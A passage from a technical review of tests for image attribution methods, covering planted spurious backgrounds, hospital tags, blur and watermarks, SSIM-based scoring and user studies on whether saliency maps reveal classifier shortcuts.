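The same paper also compares the routes that the score takes through the network, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions of routes and 1 for distributions with no route in common. This distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized, even for αβ-LRP, whose maps stayed fairly similar. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to how much the map changed. The calculation can therefore depend on the weights even when most of that dependence isn't visible in the finished map, and the paper accepts that such a map still fails the weight test. On VGG-16, the distance for αβ-LRP is 1 even between two photographs of the same class in an unchanged network, so it can't distinguish the effect of random weights from that of an ordinary change of picture.

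## Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

Randomization and occlusion tests can rank attribution methods in opposite orders, and neither provides a correct map to compare the methods against. An experimenter can create one by planting a spurious feature in the training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used backgrounds as the spurious feature. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then checked whether 15 attribution methods highlighted the background. They concluded that the maps did identify it. Even guided backpropagation scored well, although its maps don't depend on a network's last layers.

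### A network that learned the scenery

Ribeiro and colleagues had used a similar design earlier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

Adebayo and colleagues used 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of birds, from collections that mark each animal's outline, so they could cut the animals out and paste them onto other backgrounds. They trained a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers on 8,600 of the photographs, and it classified 94 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. They then trained the same architecture on the pictures with pasted animals.

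A network may ignore a planted feature, even one that predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives the example of a watermark added to X-rays. If the medical signs already allow high accuracy, the network doesn't need the watermark. The paper reassigns some labels so that the original features no longer predict the labels well and the network has to use the planted feature.

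Adebayo and colleagues instead tested the network after training and found that it had learned the background. It told pictures of sky from pictures of bamboo forest, with no animals in either, with 97 per cent accuracy, the same as for animals on their usual backgrounds.

This check doesn't show that the network ignored the animals. Testing it on a bird against a bamboo background would show whether the animal or the background has more influence. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran that comparison on a similar design in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They pasted aeroplanes onto coasts and cats into bedrooms and trained a ResNet-18.

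| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual pairs | 96.65% |
| Background without object | 90.10% |
| Object without background | 58.45% |
| Swapped pairs (cat on a coast, aeroplane in a bedroom) | 64.55% |

The order of the labels in their table implies that the background determines the correct label for the swapped pairs. The network therefore followed the background in about 65 per cent of these pictures and the object in the other 35 per cent, so a correct attribution map would probably assign some importance to the object too. The same may be true of the birds and dogs.

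### Two masks

Let $b_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ belongs to the background and 0 if it belongs to the animal. Let $E(x)$ be a method's map for the full picture and $E(x^{\text{bg}})$ its map for the same background without the animal. Adebayo and colleagues compared $E(x)$ with two ground-truth masks:

$$G^{(1)}_i=b_i,\qquad G^{(2)}_i=b_i\,E_i(x^{\text{bg}})$$

The first mask spreads the attribution evenly over the background and gives the animal none. The second also gives the animal none, but takes its values for the background from the method under test. These are the average SSIM scores over 190 pictures for most of the methods:

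| Method | First mask | Second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| DeconvNet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| LRP-ε | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |

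Squared SmoothGrad squares each score in a SmoothGrad map. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad computes the gradient for many noisy copies of the picture, but it takes the variance of each pixel's derivatives instead of their average.

By a common rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity and a score above 0.75 means high similarity. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second mask, and all but two scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the first. Maps of random noise had an average SSIM of 0.000003 with the real maps, but noise is a very weak baseline because it has none of the photograph's outlines.

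### What the second mask rewards

The second mask mostly tests whether a method produces the same map for the background with and without the animal. Many methods would do so even if the network did not use the background. The following argument is inferred from the formula, since the experiment included neither an edge filter nor a network trained without the spurious link.

Take an edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all. The background pixels are identical in the two pictures, so the filter finds the same edges there, except along the animal's outline. Suppose the animal covers a share $q$ of the picture, and let $s$ be the average SSIM within that area. The total score is then about

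$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\,s$$

If the animal covers a fifth of the picture and the maps have nothing in common there, the score is 0.80. That is within the range of the real methods' scores and close to guided backpropagation's 0.82.

A perfect map from a network that uses only the animal could score 0.80 as well. The map would be blank over the background, the network's map of the bare scenery would also be blank, and SSIM counts two blank windows as identical. This doesn't hold if the software stretches the faint map of the bare scenery to full brightness. A perfect map from a network that uses only the background would score 1. Scores under the second mask therefore differ little between networks that rely on opposite parts of the image.

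VarGrad's 0.98 probably has a similar cause. Squaring reduces a score from 10 per cent of the maximum to 1 per cent. A variance is an average of squares, so VarGrad, like squared SmoothGrad, gives maps with a few bright points and near-zero values elsewhere. Two such maps of the same scenery have an SSIM close to 1, even if their bright points are in different places.

### What the first mask rewards

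The first mask doesn't depend on the method under test, and a perfect map from a network that used only the animal would score near 0 against it. But the mask requires attribution to cover the whole background evenly. A network may need only a few bamboo stems or a patch of blue sky to classify the image, and a faithful map would then leave most of the background dark.

SSIM heavily penalizes dim maps. Where the mask is constant at 1 and a map has mean $\mu$ and little variation, the score is about $2\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, so a map with an average brightness of 0.03 scores about 0.06. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad score close to this, so their low scores don't show that they missed the background.

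The moderate scores of the other methods may be partly due to how the software scaled the maps. If it shifted maps with negative scores so that they ran from 0 to 1, an attribution of zero would become mid-grey, or 0.5, and the formula would give 0.8 for every background window of an empty map. If the animal covered a fifth of the picture, the total would be 0.64, about what most methods got.

This would explain why squaring the SmoothGrad map, which removes all negative values, cut its score from 0.63 to 0.063, but it is only a conjecture. The paper's appendix also mentions a range from −1 to 1 for maps with negative scores, and its formula for the gradient map takes absolute values, which would rule out the shift for that method.

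He and colleagues got nearly the reverse order with a mask like the first one. Integrated Gradients scored 0.25, while a version that averages squared maps over noisy copies of the input scored 0.81. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different networks, data and squared methods. He and colleagues took the higher score as a sign of a more faithful method, because in their example Integrated Gradients marked both the sky and the aeroplane. But their network followed the object in about a third of the swapped pictures, so marking both may have been right.

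### Why guided backpropagation does well here

The plain gradient scored 0.83 on the second mask and guided backpropagation scored 0.82, each with a standard error of 0.013. So the test doesn't distinguish a method that depends on the last layers from one that doesn't.

The results probably differ because the planted-background test changes the picture and keeps the network fixed, while the parameter randomization test does the reverse. A program that redraws the edges of its input produces the same background map in the first test, which earns a high score, and the same map in the second, which counts as failure. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation largely redraws the image, so it should do well on the first test and badly on the second.

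Guided backpropagation may also have detected something the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld found that its maps left out shapes that a network had learned to ignore, probably because the early and middle layers filtered them out. A network trained on sky and bamboo could filter out the animals in the same way. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train a second network on birds and dogs with random backgrounds and make guided backpropagation maps of the same pictures. If the maps marked the bamboo just as strongly for this network, the method's score of 0.82 would not be evidence that it had detected the spurious link.

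Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already used a control of this kind. They pasted objects from ten classes onto scenes from ten classes, in every combination, and used these 100,000 pictures to train one ResNet-50 network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7 per cent, about chance level, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. An attribution method should therefore give the object much more weight for the first network than for the second. Among the methods that produce attribution maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

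In a second experiment, they pasted a dog into all the pictures of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain a dog, the less useful it is for identifying the scene. With a dog in bamboo forests only, the network recognized 97 per cent of bamboo forests with the dog and 78 per cent without it. With a dog in every class, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in usefulness. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible throughout.

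This supports the explanation that guided backpropagation mostly redraws edges. But the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also changed far less than Grad-CAM, so the lack of a control weakens the 2020 result for those methods too. *Feature salience* reports that attribution to a watermark is much the same whether or not the network learned to use it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a measure of false alarms and a normal network as a control.

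### Flipped labels, random layers and the wrong dataset

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps reveal three other faults, the first of which was labelling errors in the training data. They flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures of birds and dogs. The network's accuracy was 93.2 per cent on the training set and 88 per cent on the test set. They then compared its maps of mislabelled pictures with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on the right labels. For every method, the SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, and they concluded that the maps might not help anyone find labelling errors.

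However, many of these maps may have been similar for good reason. If the training accuracy was measured against the flipped labels, a network that learned only the correct ones would have scored about 90 per cent. To reach 93.2 per cent, the network must have memorized at least a third of the wrong labels. For up to two thirds of the mislabelled pictures, it may have predicted the true class, perhaps from the same features as the other network.

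The choice of output also matters. A sigmoid network with two classes often has a single output, where evidence for "bird" is evidence against "dog", so a map of absolute values is the same for both classes. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), one referee asked which class the maps explained when the network was wrong. Another suggested explaining the training loss instead, which depends on the label because it measures how badly the prediction fits it.

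Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on the model, seem better suited to finding mislabelled examples. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled pictures, Adebayo and colleagues had to check 11 per cent of the training set on average to find them. Checking in random order would mean going through about half the set.

The second fault was an accidental loss of weights. Adebayo and colleagues repeated cascading randomization on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet photographs. Like Sixt and colleagues, they found that the maps from several modified backpropagation methods hardly changed when they randomized the upper layers.

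For the third fault, they gave networks pictures from the wrong dataset. They drew maps of Fashion MNIST clothes from a network trained on such clothes, then from networks trained on other pictures, and compared the results. Two of the comparisons were:

| Method | SSIM, digits network | Rank correlation, digits network | SSIM, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
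| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Adebayo and colleagues describe this as visual similarity with essentially no correlation between the pixel rankings. That fits the first two rows but not guided backpropagation, which gave partly the same ranking for networks trained on clothes, digits and ImageNet photographs. A referee asked how to interpret a high SSIM without rank correlation. The blank surroundings of the clothes probably explain much of the high SSIM.

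### What 54 people made of the maps

People may miss a network's reliance on the background even when an attribution map marks it correctly. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80 per cent had some experience of machine learning. They played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

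The classifier was a ResNet-50 that distinguished ten breeds. In the spurious version, each breed had its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas. These were the average ratings:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, people clearly preferred the normal network, giving it a median rating of 4 and the spurious network a median of 2. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the spurious network slightly higher, although the median was 3 for both. Some participants still recommended the spurious network, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method's ability to mark a spurious background might not lead to reliable decisions.

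Participants more firmly rejected the other faulty networks, which had a random last layer, were trained on random labels, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data. (For random labels, the paper gives SmoothGrad a median of 2 and a mean of 1.31. A median of 2 on this scale requires a mean of at least 1.5, so the paper may have swapped the medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.) When asked for their reasons, participants mostly cited the predicted labels, which were plainly wrong, and seldom the maps.

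The study's summary, that people relied mainly on predictions, therefore describes the three faults visible without a map. But the spurious network's answers looked right as long as each breed appeared on its usual background, and for that network most participants said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. According to the NeurIPS reviews, participants could apparently choose only one reason. Someone who noticed both a wrong label and an odd map would probably have picked the label, so the answers may understate how much people used the maps.

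The study had no group that saw the predictions without maps, so it can't show how much the maps helped. The pasted backgrounds may have looked suspicious on their own, but that can't explain why ratings of the same spurious network ranged from 1.98 to 3.05 depending on the attribution method.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reads these results more favourably. She reviewed 68 user studies and found that attribution maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or bug. She counts the 2020 study as evidence for this because people who saw the maps were less likely to recommend the biased network, though she notes that they didn't fully reject it.

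Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, included the missing comparisons. They trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the background and tested 242 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without seeing any maps. While studying, some people saw attribution maps, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier.

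| Maps shown while studying | Correct predictions in the third round |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Visually striking areas | 61.4% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% |
| Gradient | 73.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Over all three rounds, only Grad-CAM, occlusion maps and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. The control maps didn't help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier rather than from having something extra to look at. This is stronger evidence that a map can lead people to a planted background than the 2020 ratings were. But everyone in this part of the experiment studied a biased classifier, so the results can't show how often the same maps would make people suspect a sound one.

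## Hospital tags, stripes and blur that the user is not told about

In the planted-background experiments, the people who scored the maps knew where the spurious feature was, but an engineer who takes over a finished network usually doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images. In 2022 they tested whether attribution maps or two other kinds of explanation would reveal this to her. They concluded that explanations can confirm a visible spurious feature that the user already suspects, but can't be relied on to reveal one that nobody suspects.

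### Three signals and a spurious score

The experiments used X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. The 12,282 hand X-rays in the training set fell into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty, and the 5,778 knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis. Adebayo and colleagues planted one of three signals at a time: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each signal marked a single class, which was pre-puberty in the hand X-rays and grade 2 in the knee X-rays.

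They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s, five of each type with different random seeds. To check that a network had really learned the signal, they took pictures that it did not assign to the marked class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$. If $x^{+}$ is the picture $x$ with the signal added, the spurious score is

$$P\big(\text{prediction for }x^{+}\text{ is }j\;\big|\;\text{prediction for }x\text{ is not }j\big)$$

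If a network assigns 160 clean hand X-rays to the other four stages, and adding the tag moves 140 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.875. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

This is a better check than the one in the 2020 study of birds and dogs, where the network only had to recognize scenery without an animal in it. Here the bones are still in the image, and the tag has to outweigh them. But the two thresholds exclude networks whose predictions the tag changes only some of the time, which are probably common and harder to detect.

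### Four maps of one hand

Given an X-ray of a teenager's hand from the late-puberty class, the normal network should predict late puberty with or without the tag. The spurious network may also predict late puberty for the clean X-ray, but will probably predict pre-puberty when the tag is present. Two networks and two versions of the X-ray give four attribution maps. The fifth image is a ground-truth mask, white on the tag and black elsewhere.

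Adebayo and colleagues compared these images by SSIM. They had three main measures and a variant of the third:

| Measure | First image | Second image | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known signal | Spurious network's map, with tag | Mask | The map marks the tag |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network's map, without tag | Normal network's map, without tag | The map gives no hint of a fault |
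| False alarm | Normal network's map, with tag | Spurious network's map, with tag | A sound network looks like a faulty one |
| False alarm against the mask | Normal network's map, with tag | Mask | The map marks a tag that the network ignores |

The name "cause for concern" is confusing, because a *low* score is the one that might alert a user.

For the tagged X-ray of the teenager's hand, a perfect method would mark only the tag in the spurious network's map. In the normal network's map, it would ignore the tag and mark the parts of the hand that show age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. We would therefore expect it to score high on detection and low on both false-alarm measures.

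It is less clear what the spurious network's map of the clean X-ray should look like. Only one of the five stages has a tag, so the network still needs the bones to tell the other four apart. A correct map might therefore show the same joints as the normal network's map, in which case a high cause-for-concern score would not indicate a fault in the method. A correct map might also give some attribution to the empty corner where the tag would go, since the absence of a tag is evidence against pre-puberty.

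### Guided backpropagation and the tag

These are the average scores for hand X-rays with the tag:

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

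Guided backpropagation did best at marking the known tag, which Adebayo and colleagues note contradicts earlier findings. It also scored highest on the other three measures, where high scores are bad. Its maps of a clean hand looked much the same for both networks, and its maps of a tagged hand came closest to a false alarm. The same held for the knee X-rays and the dogs, and the results for the stripes were similar.

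A printed tag has sharp edges, so a method that redraws the edges of its input should produce this pattern. But the scores against the mask also depend on how dark a map is. If the tag covers 4 per cent of the X-ray, a completely black map would match the mask everywhere else and score about 0.96, higher than any real method. Part of guided backpropagation's score of 0.81 may therefore come from its map having fewer faint specks in the background than the gradient's.

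The false-alarm measure has the same problem, since most of both maps may be black. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, show how severe this problem can be, using artificial maps for pictures of simple shapes, some with a planted stripe. The ideal maps marked the stripe for a spurious network and the shape for a normal one, while other maps were pure noise.

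| Artificial maps | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The ideal method never gives a false alarm, yet it scores 0.990 for false alarms. On two of the measures it is almost impossible to tell apart from noise. (Noise that fills the whole range of values has an SSIM near zero, so the noise in these maps was probably faint.)

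We can partly correct for dark maps by subtracting the last column of the first table from the first. Both columns compare maps of tagged pictures with the same mask, but only one of the two networks uses the tag. The difference shows how much better the map fits the mask when the tag matters:

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
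| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps fit the tag slightly better for networks that did not use it. Given the standard errors, only the guided backpropagation maps fit the tag clearly better for networks that used it. This is surprising because those maps do not depend on the last layers, but a normal network may filter out the tag in its early layers, as Yona and Greenfeld's networks probably did with the added shapes.

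However, all the differences are small. Someone who sees a tag light up in a single map can't infer much from it, because the tag would often light up in a normal network's map too.

### Blur

Blurring the background changes texture rather than adding an object, and Adebayo and colleagues call it a non-visible signal. The networks learned it well enough to pass the 0.85 threshold. The maps did badly at showing it, even when the researchers knew where to look:

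| Method | Known signal: hands | Knees | Dogs | Cause for concern: hands | False alarm: hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The mask may explain part of the drop from the tag scores. Dark maps score well against the mask for a tag, which is mostly black, but poorly against the mask for a blurred background, which is white over a large area. Blurring also removes the edges that guided backpropagation tends to highlight, which puts that method at a further disadvantage.

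The paper's appendix also lists values of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the four methods on hand X-rays with blur, under the undefined heading "SISM-GT". The heading probably refers to the known-signal score, because the appendix's row for the tag is fairly close to the known-signal scores in the main table. If so, the two tables contradict each other about whether the maps mark the blur.

Even so, attribution maps are poorly suited to showing this kind of fault. If a map highlights the whole background, a user can see which area the network used, but not whether it responded to blur, brightness or something else there.

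### A difference with nothing to compare it to

As a rule of thumb, the study treats an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity. The gradient's cause-for-concern score on the hand X-rays was 0.37, so its maps of clean X-rays differed considerably between the normal and the spurious networks. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored about the same. By the paper's definition, scores this low mean that a user might notice something. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps don't indicate an unknown tag.

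They infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a fault when the signal is absent, because the false-alarm scores are usually higher than the cause-for-concern scores. This doesn't follow from the scores alone, since the tag's outline may appear in both networks' maps of a tagged X-ray, which would make those maps more alike than the maps of a clean X-ray. Guided backpropagation is also an exception on the hand X-rays, with 0.68 for false alarm and 0.75 for cause for concern.

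A better reason for the same conclusion is that the engineer has only one network, and the cause-for-concern measure compares that network's map with one from a normal network. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, sets out her two options. She can list possible spurious features and test each of them. This works only if the real one is on her list and the method doesn't raise false alarms. Or she can inspect maps of ordinary pictures, but then something about them has to look wrong without any comparison. We can't tell from an SSIM of 0.37 with a map she has never seen whether anything would look wrong to her.

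The blur results support this. The gradient's cause-for-concern score on the hands was lower for blur (0.28) than for the tag (0.37). If a low score meant that users would notice the fault, blur would be easier to discover than the tag.

Retraining alone could also explain the low scores. Two normal networks with different random starting weights may reach the same accuracy by using somewhat different features. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the effect by training 30 networks of the same design on the same pictures. For each picture they computed the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and divided the length of one by the length of the other:

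$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that changes from network to network is larger than the part they share. If we treat the networks as independent draws, the ratio also gives the approximate cosine similarity between the maps of any two of them:

$$\cos\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2}=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

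For ResNet-18 networks trained on ten ImageNet classes, the results were:

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity of two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.36 | 0.85 |

All 30 networks were about equally accurate, between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, and none had a planted signal, yet their gradient maps had little in common. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and varied only the randomness of training, the gradient's ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the order of the training pictures matters too. Grad-CAM looks far more stable, but its maps have no negative values, and such maps always have some similarity.

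The same effect occurs with medical images. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks of the same design, trained to diagnose glaucoma on different parts of a set of eye photographs. For two of the four designs, the median correlation between the networks' saliency maps was generally between 0 and 0.25. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, chest X-ray networks that differed only in their starting weights varied substantially in how well their maps overlapped with regions marked by experts.

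These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.37, because the measures differ and the 2022 study used absolute gradients, which are probably more alike after retraining. The obvious control is to compare two normal networks with each other, much as Lucatelli and colleagues compared two random ones. Adebayo and colleagues had five networks of each kind but report no such comparison. If two normal networks also scored 0.37, the tag would not explain the difference between the normal and the spurious networks.

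### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo and colleagues separated the effect of the signal from the effect of retraining. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks and made Integrated Gradients maps with all of them. They then trained a second classifier to tell spurious from normal networks, using maps from 70 networks of each kind. They tested it on maps of new pictures from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time. A difference that varied at random between networks wouldn't help, because the classifier wasn't trained on maps from these networks.

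The pictures came from two sets of computer-drawn shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture.

| Signal | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, clean pictures of other classes | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, clean pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
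| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The columns for clean pictures are the most striking, because these pictures contained no signal and belonged to classes that the signal never marked. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was almost always right about these pictures, although people could see nothing unusual in the maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a good deal of information about spurious features that people often can't perceive.

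This shows that retraining can't explain all of the difference. But it doesn't help the engineer much, because the second classifier was trained on 70 networks that all relied on the signal it was meant to detect. To build such a classifier for knee X-rays, she would already have to know about the hospital tag. The second classifier might also have picked up some other side effect of training on altered pictures, and the experiment didn't test whether a classifier trained on stripes would detect a network that relied on squares.

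### Two hundred people, half-informed

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the user sees only clean images. In a hospital, the engineer would probably see tagged X-rays too, and might notice a bright tag in a map even without having suspected it. To study how people use explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the 2020 study.

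The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. TCAV measures whether a class's logit rises when a layer's activations move towards a concept the user defined with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their estimated effect on the loss for a given test picture.

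The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who did not know about the signals did not clearly reject the spurious network, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only TCAV brought the median rating below the middle of the scale.

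"Ineffective" is a little too strong for the first group, though. Their median rating of the spurious network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues mark all three results as statistically significant. Influence functions also lowered the rating of the normal network, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. But with SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the spurious one. The explanations raised some doubt, but hardly enough to keep a faulty network out of use.

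The SmoothGrad row counts more against attribution maps. Its medians are the same in both groups, so knowing about the signals didn't help people use the maps. The informed group's lower rating was not statistically significant. The SSIM scores had suggested that maps work for a visible signal once the user knows about it. They may have failed here partly because participants had to decide from a few maps whether a bright tag was evidence of a fault, and maps of normal networks show bright tags too. SmoothGrad did better in the 2020 study, but there the planted feature was the entire background.

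TCAV has an advantage with informed users because it scores a concept that the user names. On the hand X-rays, it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but struggled with the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores didn't differ detectably between normal and spurious networks. Influence functions likewise needed a test picture containing the signal to bring up training pictures with the same signal.

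Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments, so that nobody would have to think of the tag. It separated the tag into its own segment in only 25 per cent of the pictures and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

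## Watermarks and distractors that the model may not use

An attribution map may highlight a tag because the model relies on it, or simply because the tag stands out in the picture, as the false alarms for hospital tags suggest. The best-known evidence that maps reveal real shortcuts comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which used LRP to discover that a classifier recognized horses in photographs by a photographer's source tag.

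### A source tag on the horses

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures in 20 object classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural model that feeds statistics about small patches of a picture to a linear classifier. The two recognized horses almost equally well, with an average precision (a standard accuracy score) of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher classifier.

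For one horse photograph, the network's LRP map marked the horse and its rider, but the Fisher classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained the source tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset.

They confirmed their suspicion by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output and map stayed practically the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

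The case became standard evidence for attribution methods because nobody had planted the tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag, and test accuracy couldn't reveal it because the test pictures had tags too. The case also had a memorable name, Clever Hans. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts the story of the original Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading his questioners' faces.

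The classifier had another shortcut besides the tag. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already found that its maps for "boat" mostly marked the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues later gave it an image of a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as "aeroplane".

The edited pictures proved that the classifier used the tag, while the map only showed the researchers where to edit. They didn't measure how often LRP marks a tag that a classifier ignores. In the network's map of the horse, LRP didn't mark the ignored tag, but the network received smaller images than the Fisher classifier, so it may barely have been able to detect the tag.

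### Cats and dogs with a watermark

In February 2026, the *XAI-TRIS* researchers and Marta Oliveira ran the missing check in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent white watermark, made up of a logo and some text. In the balanced version, half of the pictures in each class had the watermark, so it could not help predict the animal. The third version had no watermarks.

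They trained small convolutional networks with three convolutional and two fully connected layers on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture (0.5 for guessing).

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
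|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
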